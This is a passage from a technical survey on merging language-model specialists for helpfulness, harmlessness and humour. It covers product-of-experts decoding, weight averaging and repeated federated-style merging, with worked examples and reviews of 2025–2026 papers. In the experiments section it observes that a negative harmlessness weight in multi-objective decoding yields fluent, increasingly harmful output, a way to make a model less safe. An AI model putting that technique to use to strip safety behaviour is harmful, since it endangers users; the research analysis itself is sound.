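| Harmlessness specialist | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Equal product | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

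Before normalisation, the careful answer scores $\sqrt{0.30\times0.30}=0.30$, while the full answer and the refusal each score $\sqrt{0.69\times0.01}\approx0.08$. The product favours the careful answer because both specialists give it a substantial probability, even though it is not the most probable reply for either. Averaging the probabilities is equivalent to tossing a coin to choose which specialist replies, so 70% of users get either the full answer or the refusal.

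The careful answer wins because both specialists rank it a fairly close second. If each gave it only 0.05, with 0.94 for its favourite and 0.01 for the other extreme, the product would be 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this limit for two policies trained at different levels of risk. If the policies don't differ too much from each other, mixing them cannot recover a behaviour that both make very unlikely.

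### How a weak penalty hides the compromise

The product can find a compromise only if the specialists' probabilities contain information about it. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with four replies. The first is perfect for one value and terrible for the other, the second is the reverse, the third is fairly good on both, and the fourth is mediocre on both. Without any penalty, each specialist gives its favourite reply a probability of one and every other reply zero. These probabilities would be the same if the third and fourth replies were swapped, so no method that uses only the specialists can tell which of the two is better.

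A very weak penalty causes nearly the same problem. In the invented scores for the painkiller question, the careful reply, which states the dosing limits, scored 0.8 for helpfulness, and the reply that approves the dose scored 0.9. With $\kappa=0.1$ and a uniform reference, the helpfulness specialist gives the careful reply a probability of 0.27, and the equal product gives it 0.91. With $\kappa=0.001$, the value that Bai and colleagues used on their own reward scale, the specialist's probability for the careful reply falls to about $10^{-43}$. The product would still favor the careful reply if that probability were accurate, but a reply that rare never comes up in training, so nothing keeps its probability accurate.

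Shi and colleagues also bound the error caused by imperfect specialists. If every log-probability is within $\mathcal L$ of its ideal value, and $C$ limits how far the actual and ideal specialists are from the reference, then the product's KL divergence from the optimum is at most $2e^{C}\mathcal L$. But $\mathcal L$ is the largest error over all replies, including those never sampled in training, so the bound is not very informative for specialists trained with a weak penalty.

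### Mixing tokens and mixing whole replies

The formula multiplies the probabilities of complete replies. Normalising that product exactly would require summing it over every possible reply, so practical methods multiply the probabilities of the next token, normalise, pick a token and repeat. This produces a different distribution over replies from the one the formula defines.

Suppose both specialists begin half their replies with "First" and half with "Yes". After "First", both give the careful answer. After "Yes", the helpfulness specialist gives the full answer 99% of the time, and the harmlessness specialist backs out 99% of the time. Mixing token by token leaves the two openings equally likely, so half the replies are careful. Mixing whole replies makes 83% of them careful, because the specialists' disagreement after "Yes" lowers the combined probability of replies that begin that way.

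Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, give the exact relation between the two distributions:

$$\pi_{\text{whole}}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{token}}(y)}{Z}\prod_t Z_t .$$

$Z_t$ is the sum of the unnormalised products at step $t$. For an ordinary weighted product, it equals 1 when the specialists agree about the next token and is smaller when they disagree. In the example, it is about 0.2 after "Yes" and 1 after "First".

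They used this relation to measure the gap for combinations of two, four and eight specialists. The two distributions grew further apart with more specialists, but correcting for the difference changed the combined reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations. The token-by-token version was slightly closer to a model trained on the combined reward. However, these specialists had learned surface features of text, such as formality and sentence length, and their replies had at most 96 tokens. Values that clash only after several sentences could produce a larger gap.

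*Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) proves that a related token-level rule is exact when at most one specialist differs from the starting model at each point in the text. This condition may roughly hold for mathematics and code. The paper's combination of a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist scored 30.5% on a coding benchmark, above the coding specialist's 24.4%, and kept most of the mathematics specialist's ability. With more than two specialists, text quality fell sharply because the combined model no longer ended its output reliably. Helpfulness and harmlessness specialists don't meet the condition on borderline requests, where both change the probabilities of the same words.

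### When averaged weights give the product

Just before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a score for each token, called a logit. The probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so averaging two models' logits multiplies their probabilities. Write $z(\theta)$ for the logits of a model with weights $\theta$. If the specialists stay close to the starting model, $z$ is nearly linear in the weights, and

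$$z\Big(\theta_0+\sum_i c_i\tau_i\Big)\;\approx\; z(\theta_0)+\sum_i c_i\,\nabla z(\theta_0)\,\tau_i\;\approx\;\sum_i c_i\,z(\theta_i),$$

where the last step uses coefficients that sum to one. Averaging weights therefore approximates the token-by-token product. If the approximation held perfectly in the three-reply example, with each reply a single token, the merged model would give the careful answer 64% of the time, not 30%.

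Rame and colleagues prove a similar result, that averaging weights approximates combining predictions when the weights remain close. The two are identical if fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer, as Shi and colleagues point out. Otherwise, for two specialists separated by $\delta=\theta_1-\theta_2$, the leading error in each logit is

$$-\tfrac12\,c(1-c)\,\delta^\top H\,\delta ,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of that logit. Doubling the distance between the specialists roughly quadruples the error, which is another reason to expect long training to damage an average. A developer can check the approximation without any new training by running the merged model and the specialists on the same prompts and comparing the merged logits with the average of the specialists' logits.

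This analysis is consistent with the quadratic one, in which the right coefficients depended on curvature as well as importance, because the KL penalty gives the objectives of nearby specialists nearly the same curvature. Since $J_i$ equals a constant minus $\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_i)$, its curvature near the optimum comes from how quickly the output probabilities change with the weights, which is similar for specialists that are close together. Setting $c_i=p_i$ is therefore right for them, but their curvatures can differ again as they move apart.

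Low-rank adapters add a complication. An adapter stores its change to a weight matrix as a product $AB$ of two small matrices, and *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) defines merging as averaging the $A$s and the $B$s separately. For two specialists with equal coefficients, this gives

$$\tfrac14\,(A_1B_1+A_1B_2+A_2B_1+A_2B_2).$$

Each specialist's own change enters at a quarter of its strength instead of half, and the two mixed terms don't correspond to anything either specialist learned. Averaging the full products $A_1B_1$ and $A_2B_2$ avoids both problems.

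The angle between specialists' task vectors is a poor predictor of whether the specialists will interfere. Ilharco and colleagues speculated that nearly perpendicular task vectors can be added with little interference. Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 specialists on 20 different rewards and found that their task vectors were almost perpendicular, but the resulting changes in log-probability varied along only about half as many directions as the rewards did. Specialists with almost perpendicular task vectors can therefore still affect the same outputs.

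### A theorem against merging

Rame and colleagues' stronger hypothesis implies that, for any importance weights, some average of the specialists is the joint optimum. Shi and colleagues prove that this can fail. For almost all types of penalty, including KL, there is at least one network and set of rewards where no average is optimal. They describe the hypothesis as false for "almost all" policies trained with a penalty of this general kind, but "almost all" refers to the types of penalty, so the theorem doesn't show that most trained specialists merge badly.

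Their counterexample for KL has three replies and three rewards, each of which gives 1 to its own reply and 0 to the others. The reference is uniform and $\kappa=1$. The network has two layers and three hidden units, and specialist $i$ uses only unit $i$, whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 1. Averaging with coefficients $c_1,c_2,c_3$ multiplies both of unit $i$'s weights by $c_i$, so the logits become $c_1^2,c_2^2,c_3^2$.

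For importance weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the ideal logits are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, or the same numbers with a constant $t$ added. Matching them would require

$$\sqrt{t}+\sqrt{t+\tfrac13}+\sqrt{t+\tfrac23}=1,$$

but the left side is already about 1.39 when $t=0$. The loss is modest, though. If the coefficients equal the importance weights, the average has a KL divergence of only 0.005 from the optimum, and it achieves about 87% of the improvement over the reference model that joint training could achieve.

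The construction also depends on the specialists using different hidden units. If all three had the same first layer and differed only in the second, the logits would be linear in the weights that changed, and averaging would reach every optimum. Specialists with a shared start fall between these two cases, since fine-tuning changes many layers but usually only slightly. A shared start helps less for most penalties other than KL. Averaging weights in a linear network still gives the product of the probabilities, but the optimum follows a different rule, so averaging can miss it even when the specialists differ only in a final linear layer.

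Shi and colleagues' second example involves attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each token draws on the others. Attention multiplies a query matrix $Q$ by a key matrix $K$. Reversing the signs of both leaves their product, and so the model's behavior, unchanged. But if one specialist has $Q$ and $K$ and another has $-Q$ and $-K$, averaging the two equally makes both matrices zero, and attention then gives all tokens the same weight.

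The researchers compared weight averaging with multi-objective decoding on two T5-large models, one trained for relevance and the other for factual accuracy. The two methods performed about equally well at first. After the researchers flipped the signs in the last two layers of one model, weight averaging became noticeably worse. The flip did not change that model's outputs, so it could not affect multi-objective decoding, which uses only the outputs.

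Ordinary fine-tuning from a shared start is very unlikely to produce such a flip, because the weights would have to move far enough to cross zero. The example shows that a developer can't tell from two models' behaviour alone whether their weights will average well. This is more of a concern for models from separate training runs than for value specialists.

Even when specialists start from the same model, the linear approximation may not hold. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) compares specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following, all fine-tuned from Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy fell sharply as the average moved away from any one specialist when each had trained only on its own subject, but averages that weighted the specialists more evenly did much better when each had trained on a mixture.

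### Experiments against rewarded soups

Shi and colleagues compared weight averaging with multi-objective decoding, which combines the specialists' output probabilities. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The reward models used to train the specialists also scored the results. With the three specialists weighted equally, multi-objective decoding had a mean score of 0.44 and weight averaging had 0.39, which the paper reports as a 12.8% improvement.

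| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Equal weight average | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Equal multi-objective decoding | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The humour specialist alone has a higher mean than either combination. Picking one of the three specialists at random for each prompt would score 0.41, slightly more than the weight average, so the 12.8% improvement is over a weak baseline. These scores don't contradict the theory, because the product maximises reward minus the KL penalty, and a specialist can get a higher reward by moving further from the reference.

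The two methods also balanced the values differently. Shi and colleagues tried ten settings that mixed all three values. In every one, the weight average was more helpful and less harmless than multi-objective decoding with the same coefficients. Multi-objective decoding had the higher weighted score in seven settings, and the weight average had the higher score in the other three, all of which gave helpfulness a coefficient of at least 0.4. The same coefficients evidently produce different trade-offs in the two methods, so it is fairer to compare models that match on one value. The weight average with equal coefficients scored 0.49 for helpfulness, as did multi-objective decoding with coefficients of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Of these two models, the one using multi-objective decoding scored 0.12 lower for harmlessness and 0.45 higher for humour.

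A test on specialists that had stopped training early favoured multi-objective decoding more clearly. Shi and colleagues used the KL version of DPO to train three specialists, for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. Multi-objective decoding averaged 59.5 across five quality scores, higher than any of the specialists, while the weight average scored 57.8, lower than two of the three.

The two methods differed most when the researchers gave harmlessness a negative weight, which moves the result beyond the helpfulness specialist. With weights of 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, both methods still produced fluent text. From 3 and −2 onwards, the weight-averaged model repeated a single word, which suggests that the linear approximation no longer held. Multi-objective decoding remained fluent and became increasingly harmful. Anyone who can read a harmlessness specialist's probabilities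 can therefore use them to make another model less safe.

### How close the product comes to joint training

Shi and colleagues got mixed results when they compared multi-objective decoding with joint training. Multi-objective decoding generally did better on Reddit summaries but worse when balancing harmlessness against humour, and it did slightly worse than a jointly trained model on a safety dataset.

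Hamidieh and colleagues tested the prediction more directly by training models on combined rewards and checking whether the product behaved like them. They trained one pair of specialists, for helpfulness and harmlessness, from the small model Qwen3-0.6B, and about half of the training prompts were harmful requests. For all three importance weightings, the product was closer than the reference to the jointly trained model. But its typical KL divergence from that model was still 58% of the reference's, so the prediction was only partly right.

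The training method mattered. When the specialists were trained with DPO, the product earned about as much reward as the jointly trained model, but it matched that model's behaviour more closely than the reference model did in only 13 of 32 cases. DPO learns from a fixed set of replies, which may leave the probabilities of other replies poorly determined.

With some training methods, the product of the specialists' output probabilities also stayed too close to the reference model. Some algorithms rescale every reward, so a jointly trained model moves as far from the reference as a single specialist does, but the specialists' changes partly cancel when they are averaged. Hamidieh and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the combined change by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ equally weighted and unrelated specialists. Coefficients that sum to more than one make the same adjustment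 in weight merging.

The main drawback of the product is the extra computation needed to run it. Every specialist has to process every token, so two specialists take about twice the computation of one, and the reference model also has to run if the coefficients don't sum to one. Low-rank adapters save memory, because the specialists can share one copy of the base model, but they don't remove the extra computation. The advantage of the product is that the specialists only need to share a set of tokens, so they can differ in size. Shi and colleagues combined two models with 13 billion weights and one with seven billion, which weight averaging cannot do.

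*USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, gives this overhead as one reason to merge weights. It also argues that finished texts can't be meaningfully averaged, but mixing next-token probabilities avoids that problem. *Merge and Guide* (2025) combines the two approaches by using a merged model with guided decoding, which adjusts token probabilities as the model generates text. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest distilling the product into a single model, which would need no more resources to run than a weight average but would require another round of training.

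## Repeated merging and where it settles

Averaging fully trained specialists gives a model on the line between them, but the best compromise may lie off that line. One remedy is to merge repeatedly, using the federated averaging loop with one reward per client, so that every specialist restarts from the latest average. The restarts keep the specialists close together, which helps preserve linear mode connectivity and makes averaged weights a better approximation to combined output probabilities. With several local steps per round, however, the process usually settles between the joint optimum and the plain average. For quadratic losses, a short calculation gives the exact point.

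### Client drift

*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2020) explains client drift with an example in which two clients each take three local steps from a shared model. Each step moves a client towards the model that is best for its own data. Averaging the two resulting models moves the shared model towards the midpoint of the clients' optima. The joint optimum is generally somewhere else, because it also depends on how steeply each client's loss rises. Smaller local steps reduce this error, but training then takes more rounds.

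Noisy gradients and missing clients might seem to be the real culprits, since both are common when the clients are phones. Karimireddy and colleagues rule this out with a lower bound. Let $R$ be the number of rounds, $\mu$ the smallest curvature of the losses, and $G$ a measure of how much the clients' gradients differ. For any positive $G$ and $\mu$, there are convex losses on which federated averaging with two or more local steps still has an error of at least order

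$$\frac{G^2}{\mu R^2}$$

after $R$ rounds, even though every client takes part and computes exact gradients. Joint training on the same losses cuts the error by a constant factor at each step, which is eventually far faster. *SCAFFOLD* itself adds a correction to each local step to cancel the drift.

Better engineering can't keep value specialists at the joint optimum either. The gradients of the two rewards cancel at that point, but neither is zero, so a specialist that starts there and trains on one reward will move away from it.

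### The resting point

Consider a single weight, and suppose that the loss for value $i$ is quadratic, with curvature $h_i$ and its minimum at $\theta_i$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to $\theta_i$ by $1-\eta h_i$. If specialist $i$ starts from the merged weight $w$ and takes $K$ local steps, it therefore reaches

$$\theta_i+(1-\eta h_i)^K(w-\theta_i)=w+a_i(\theta_i-w),\qquad a_i=1-(1-\eta h_i)^K .$$

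The number $a_i$ is the fraction of the way to its own optimum that the specialist covers in one round. Merging with importance weights $p_i$ moves the shared weight by $\sum_i p_i a_i(\theta_i-w)$. The process stops when this sum is zero, which happens at

$$w_{\text{rest}}=\frac{\sum_i p_i a_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i p_i a_i}.$$

The joint optimum has the same form with $h_i$ in place of $a_i$. When $K=1$, $a_i=\eta h_i$, so the step size cancels and the resting point is the joint optimum. If the steps are small enough to be stable, every $a_i$ approaches 1 as $K$ grows, and the resting point approaches the plain average, $\sum_i p_i\theta_i$. At that extreme, further rounds don't help, because each specialist returns to its own optimum in every round and the developer computes the same average again.

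*Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* (Charles and Konečný, 2021) proves the general version, in which curvature is a matrix. On quadratic losses, federated averaging is equivalent to gradient descent on a surrogate loss. In the one-weight case, the surrogate replaces each curvature $h_i$ with $a_i/\eta$. Repeated merging therefore optimises a joint objective, but its curvatures differ from those of the developer's rewards.

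In the surrogate, the developer can change how fast the model reaches the resting point by moving past the average at each merge or by adding momentum from one merge to the next. Neither changes the resting point itself, because the average update there is zero and scaling it leaves it at zero. In a single merge, by contrast, coefficients that sum to more than one do change the final model.

The two-weight network from the discussion of single merges, in which helpfulness depends mostly on $x$ and harmlessness mostly on $y$, shows how large the bias can be. With $\eta=0.1$ and equal importance, repeated merging settles at $(x,-x)$, where

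$$x=\frac{0.9^K-0.1^K}{2-0.9^K-0.1^K}.$$

| Local steps per round | Share of the way covered on $x$: helpfulness, harmlessness | Resting point | Loss on each value | Rounds to get 1,000 times closer to it | Steps per specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, 10% | (0.80, −0.80) | 1.8 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 100%, 41% | (0.42, −0.42) | 2.5 | 6 | 30 |
| 10 | 100%, 65% | (0.21, −0.21) | 3.5 | 4 | 40 |
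| 20 | 100%, 88% | (0.06, −0.06) | 4.5 | 3 | 60 |
| No limit | 100%, 100% | (0, 0) | 5.0 | 1 | no limit |

Five local steps give up about a quarter of joint training's advantage over the plain average, and twenty give up more than four-fifths.

This happens because the specialist for the value that depends most on a weight reaches its optimum early, and that value then loses influence over the weight. If both specialists start at the joint optimum, where the weight $x$ is 0.80, the first step moves the helpfulness specialist to 0.98 and the harmlessness specialist to 0.62, which leaves their average unchanged. The helpfulness specialist is then close to its own optimum of 1 and barely moves again, while the harmlessness specialist keeps moving toward its optimum of −1. After five steps they are at 1.00 and 0.06, and their average has fallen to 0.53.

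This arithmetic may also help explain why Kozodoi and colleagues got better averages from specialists that had stopped training early. If both specialists in the example start from (0, 0) and the developer merges them once, after two steps each, the result is (0.40, −0.40), with a loss of 2.6 on each value instead of 5.

### Speed against accuracy

Charles and Konečný argue that local steps make federated averaging converge in fewer rounds, but to a less accurate model. Convergence is faster because the surrogate has more even curvature than the true joint objective, and gradient descent needs fewer steps when curvature is even. Federated researchers usually describe the drift from local steps as slowing training.

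They also bound the cost in accuracy. Suppose that every client's optimum lies within a distance $C$ of some common point. Let $\kappa_0$ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature among the clients' losses, and $\kappa$ the corresponding ratio after $K$ local steps have evened the curvatures out. The distance between the resting point and the joint optimum is then at most

$$8C\,\frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}-\sqrt{\kappa}}{\sqrt{\kappa_0}+\sqrt{\kappa}} .$$

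With only one weight, the factor 8 drops to 2, and no smaller factor would work. Along $x$ in the example, $C=1$ and $\kappa_0=9$. Unlimited local steps bring $\kappa$ down to 1, so the bound is 1, while the actual distance is 0.8. The potential bias is largest when the values' optima are far apart and the losses are much steeper in some directions than in others.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what a round costs. Phones upload slowly, so a federated server has good reason to accept a slightly worse model in return for fewer rounds. A laboratory that trains all its specialists in one data centre pays mainly for training steps, and the last column of the table shows that those increase with $K$. This isn't a quirk of the example. When curvature acts on each weight separately and the steps don't overshoot, repeated merging multiplies the remaining error, per local step, by

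$$\Big(\sum_i p_i(1-\eta h_i)^K\Big)^{1/K},$$

which is never smaller than its value at $K=1$. On quadratic losses with exact gradients and a fixed step size, then, local steps save communication but not training. A developer who can train on all the rewards at once needs some other reason to merge, such as teams or computer clusters that have to work separately.

Smaller step sizes reduce the bias. When $K\eta h_i$ is small, $a_i$ is close to $K\eta h_i$, so the specialists' influence is again proportional to curvature. With five local steps and $\eta=0.01$ instead of 0.1, the example settles at (0.77, −0.77), where the loss is back to about 1.8. But cutting the distance to that point by a factor of 1,000 takes 29 rounds instead of 6.

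Mitra, Jaafar and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Convergence in Federated Learning*, describe this as a conflict between speed and accuracy. With a constant step size, the error relative to the resting point shrinks by a constant factor each round, but the resting point may be wrong. Step sizes that shrink towards zero remove the bias, provided they don't shrink so fast that the model stops before it reaches the correct point, but the error then shrinks more slowly than by any constant factor per round. The conflict persists even when every client takes part and computes exact gradients. Mitra and colleagues note that the bias disappears if clients take only one local step per round or if their losses are identical.

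In practice the step size need not start tiny. Charles and Konečný (2020), in *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods*, give a method for lowering it automatically during training, and report that good tuning is often enough for near-optimal results when there are few rounds. A laboratory can also finish with a little joint training. If the example first settles at (0.42, −0.42) with five local steps per round, three joint steps at $\eta=0.1$ lower the loss on each value from 2.5 to 1.81.

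### Drift measured at the optimum

The theory so far suggests that federated averaging should struggle whenever clients differ, yet it often works well on real data. *SCAFFOLD*'s correction should save many rounds in theory, but it makes little difference on many realistic datasets. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, argue that earlier analyses were wrong to bound drift by how far individual clients move, because only the part of those movements that doesn't cancel out affects the shared model.

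Wang and colleagues therefore define the average drift at the optimum. It takes three steps to measure:

1. Find the joint optimum.
2. Start every client there and let each take $K$ local steps on its own loss.
3. Average the clients' changes in weights and divide by $\eta K$, so that the result is on the same scale as a gradient.

The length of this average is $\rho$. If $\rho=0$, the clients' movements cancel and a model at the joint optimum stays there. Otherwise, the paper's bound on the final squared distance from the optimum contains a term proportional to $\rho^2/\mu^2$, which further rounds do not remove.

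They measured $\rho$ on handwritten characters from the FEMNIST dataset and on next-word prediction for Stack Overflow posts. In both cases they first approximated the joint optimum by ordinary training. As the number of local steps increased, the average drift stayed close to zero, while the average squared drift of individual clients slowly grew. Partway through federated training on FEMNIST, after 50 and 100 rounds, the measure based on individual clients was about ten times as large as the one based on their average.

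Wang and colleagues explain the cancellation with a simple statistical model. Clients have different inputs, but the same rule produces all their labels, apart from random noise. Each client's optimum then differs from the joint one only because of noise in its limited data, which averages out across clients. With $M$ clients and $n$ examples each, $\rho$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{nM}$. The usual measure of how much the clients' gradients differ shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so adding clients doesn't reduce it.

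Neither half of this explanation fits value specialists well. A developer typically has two or three of them, not thousands, and their rewards apply different rules to the same replies. Their optima differ systematically, so more data won't remove the gap. In the two-weight example with five local steps, the average moves about half as far from the joint optimum as each specialist does.

However, Wang and colleagues also show that $\rho$ is zero for quadratic losses with the same curvature, no matter how far apart their optima are. The comparison with combined output probabilities showed that a KL penalty with a shared reference gives nearby specialists nearly the same curvature. Specialists under a strong penalty might therefore drift very little at the optimum, even when their values conflict. There is much less reason to expect this under a penalty as weak as the one Bai and colleagues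 used.

To settle this, a developer could train one model on the weighted sum of the rewards until it stops improving, copy it once per value, train each copy on its own reward for $K$ steps, and average the copies using the importance weights. The distance in weight space between the average and the original model means little by itself, so the developer should also score the average on every reward and check whether the joint objective has fallen. Because reinforcement learning is noisy, the test would need several repetitions to separate systematic drift from chance.

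The measurement requires a jointly trained model, so a developer can't use it to avoid training one at the same scale. It would be more useful on a small model, as a guide to how often to merge a large one. If $\rho$ is very large, Wang and colleagues suggest training personalised models instead of looking for a better way to optimise a shared one. That advice is sensible for phones with different owners, but it doesn't help much with a single assistant that has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness in the same reply.

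### Iterative Rewarded Soups

Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, tested repeated merging on specialists with different rewards. Their algorithm, Iterative Rewarded Soups, works as follows:

1. Copy the reference model once for each reward.
2. Train each copy on its own reward for $K$ steps.
3. Merge the copies, using either the importance weights or whichever of several candidate sets of coefficients scores best.
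4. Restart every copy from the merged model, repeat until each has taken $T$ steps, and merge a final time.

The developer can save computation by training on only a random subset of the rewards in each round, although the experiments used all of them. If the importance weights are fixed and every reward is included, $K=1$ gives joint training and $K=T$ gives an ordinary rewarded soup.

The equivalence at $K=1$ holds for plain gradient steps. The experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient according to the recent size of that gradient. If the helpfulness gradient for a weight is large and the harmlessness gradient is small and opposite in sign, Adam can turn both into steps of similar length, so the averaged weight barely moves. In that case, merging after every step would not exactly reproduce joint training.

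#### The convergence theorem

Ghari and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches the joint optimum under certain assumptions. Let $h_{\min}$ and $h_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest curvatures of the losses, $G$ an upper limit on the size of their gradients, $\theta_0$ the starting model and $\theta^\star$ the joint optimum. Let $\Delta^\star$ be the price of compromise, meaning the joint loss at $\theta^\star$ minus the weighted loss if every value could have its own ideal specialist. In the two-weight example, $\Delta^\star$ is 1.8. When all the rewards take part in every round and have equal importance, the joint loss exceeds its minimum by at most

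$$\frac{4h_{\max}}{h_{\min}^2(\gamma+T)}\Big[3h_{\max}\Delta^\star+4(K-1)^2G^2\Big]+\frac{\gamma h_{\max}}{2(\gamma+T)}\,\|\theta_0-\theta^\star\|^2,$$

where $\gamma=\max(8h_{\max}/h_{\min},\,K)-1$.

For a fixed $K$, the bound falls to zero as $T$ grows. This does not contradict a biased resting point, because the theorem requires the step size to shrink over time, to $2/\big(h_{\min}(\gamma+t)\big)$ at step $t$. For a single merge, $K$ equals $T$, so the term $(K-1)^2$ grows faster than the denominator and the bound becomes useless. This is expected, because a plain average can permanently miss the joint optimum.

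The theorem assumes strong convexity, which means that every loss has a single minimum and its curvature never falls below some fixed positive value. Ghari and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in practice, and a language model's loss certainly violates it. Most of their proof comes from an earlier analysis of federated averaging and doesn't rely on anything specific to rewards. They also list a single learning rate for each task, although the theorem assumes a rate that decreases during training.

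They suggest that a moderate $K$ may give the best trade-off, because a large $K$ increases $\gamma$ and so reduces the term containing $\Delta^\star$. But their assumptions imply that $\Delta^\star$ is at most $G^2/(2h_{\min})$, so the $(K-1)^2$ term always grows by more than the $\Delta^\star$ term shrinks, and the bound is smallest at $K=1$. If moderate values of $K$ do better in practice, the reason must be something the convex theory leaves out.

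#### The three experiments

Each experiment used three equally important rewards. "Balance" in the table is Ghari and colleagues' measure of how evenly a model performs across the rewards. For each output, they divide the mean of its three rewards by their standard deviation, then average the results. A higher number means more even performance.

| Task | Average score: joint training | Average score: single merge | Average score: repeated merging | Balance, in the same order |
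|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 | 4.55, 4.59, 4.91 |
| Molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 | 4.19, 4.27, 3.59 |
| DNA sequences, trained with PPO | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 | 3.14, 3.82, 3.83 |
| DNA sequences, trained with RLOO | 0.579 | 0.581 | 0.583 | 3.59, 5.72, 3.99 |

The summarisation experiment is the closest to alignment. Ghari and colleagues trained the three-billion-weight language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in at most 32 tokens. They used three reward models: one for faithfulness to the post, one built to score summaries, and one for general human preferences. The average score also includes ROUGE, which measures word overlap. They merged the specialists every 40 steps of a 160-step run. Repeated merging scored highest on all three rewards, but its margins over a single merge were small: 0.693 against 0.673 for faithfulness, 0.585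 against 0.581 for the summary score, and 0.440 against 0.430 for general preference.

The comparison with joint training was probably unequal. All the methods ran for the same number of steps, but the merging methods trained three specialists for that many steps each, so they apparently used three times as many generated summaries. Their merging coefficients could also be selected from seven sets according to the resulting reward. Ghari and colleagues also say that their joint-training baseline differed from the weighted-sum formula they give for it. So the low score for joint training doesn't refute the prediction that it settles at the best point. The runs of 160 steps may also have ended long before any of the methods settled.

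The molecule experiment started with a small GPT-2 model that had learned to write chemical formulas from two million examples. The rewards favoured high polarisability, a moderate gap between two electron energy levels, and low internal energy. Merging every 4 steps of a 100-step run gave an average score 7% higher than merging once, but balance was 16% lower. Polarisability rose from 1.41 to 1.59 and the energy score from 1.55 to 1.66, while the gap score fell from 0.959 to 0.951. If the three rewards were values, the higher average would hide that one of them had not improved.

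The molecule and DNA scores also describe only each model's best outputs. Ghari and colleagues generated 10,000 candidates from each model and averaged the scores of only the Pareto-optimal ones. This suits drug discovery, where a chemist needs a few excellent molecules and can discard the rest. An assistant's users see ordinary replies as well as the best ones, and a model can produce some excellent replies without being Pareto-optimal itself.

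The DNA experiment rewarded sequences for regulatory activity in three human cell lines. When the researchers trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and merged every 8 steps of a 200-step run, repeated merging had the highest average and was as balanced as a single merge. When they switched to RLOO, an algorithm that doesn't need a second network to estimate future reward, most of the advantage disappeared, leaving an average only 0.0014 higher than for a single merge. Balance was also much worse, with a score of 0.356 for the weakest cell line, compared with 0.408 for a single merge. Changing only how they chose the merging coefficients moved the average by 0.0033, more than twice the gain from repeated merging with RLOO.

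The paper does not report how much results vary between repeated training runs. It offers the balance score as information about statistical significance, but that score measures variation between rewards, not between runs. Repeated merging had the highest average in all four comparisons, which is encouraging, but the smaller differences could easily be noise.

Ghari and colleagues cite the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as a motivation, but none of their experiments includes it. Their three summary rewards mostly agree about what a good summary is, and Rame and colleagues had already found that a single average works well for similar rewards. The experiments also didn't test honesty against pleasing the user, try unequal importance weights, or check whether a model treats reworded requests alike. Each task used only one merging interval, so we can't tell from the results whether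 the merged model moves away from the joint optimum as $K$ increases, which is the main prediction of the federated theory.

### Repeated merging with a single objective

Other recent training methods also alternate between training and merging, but they merge models that have the same objective. Identical losses are one of the cases in which the bias vanishes, so the success of these methods is weak evidence that repeated merging works when values conflict.

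Huawei's Pangu Team (2025), in *Pangu Embedded*, used such a cycle to train a reasoning model with seven billion weights. In each round the team trained the model on a teacher model's solutions, favoring problems of medium difficulty. They then averaged several checkpoints from the end of the round and added a scaled version of the average change to the previous merged model. This is the federated formula with an adjustable outer step size, except that the "clients" are successive snapshots of one training run. The merging was meant to keep the model from forgetting earlier skills as the selection of problems changed. The training was supervised and used worked solutions, so it involved no preferences between replies.

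*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) merges models between rounds of preference training. In iterative DPO, the model from one round usually becomes the reference for the next, so mistakes in the preference data can build up. Fu and Xue instead form the new reference by averaging the models from all the rounds so far, with learned coefficients. They ran three rounds on Llama 3.2-3B using the helpfulness half of Bai and colleagues' data, and reversed 10% of the preferences in the main experiments. The final model's replies won 68.4% of comparisons with those of the model before preference training. When they removed the term that keeps the coefficients spread out, the average tended to collapse onto one model and the win rate fell to 63.0%. The training did not include harmlessness, so merging here protects a single value against noisy labels.

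The most elaborate cycle comes from Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, a later paper by the lead author of *Rewarded soups*. Several copies of a language model train separately on the same reward model, and each round has three kinds of averaging:

1. During training, the KL penalty compares each copy with a moving average of its own past weights, which shifts 1% of the way towards the current weights at every step.
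2. At the end of the round, spherical interpolation combines the copies' task vectors. It averages their directions without shortening the result as much as a plain average would.
3. The next round starts from a point partway between the merged model and the model that began the current round.

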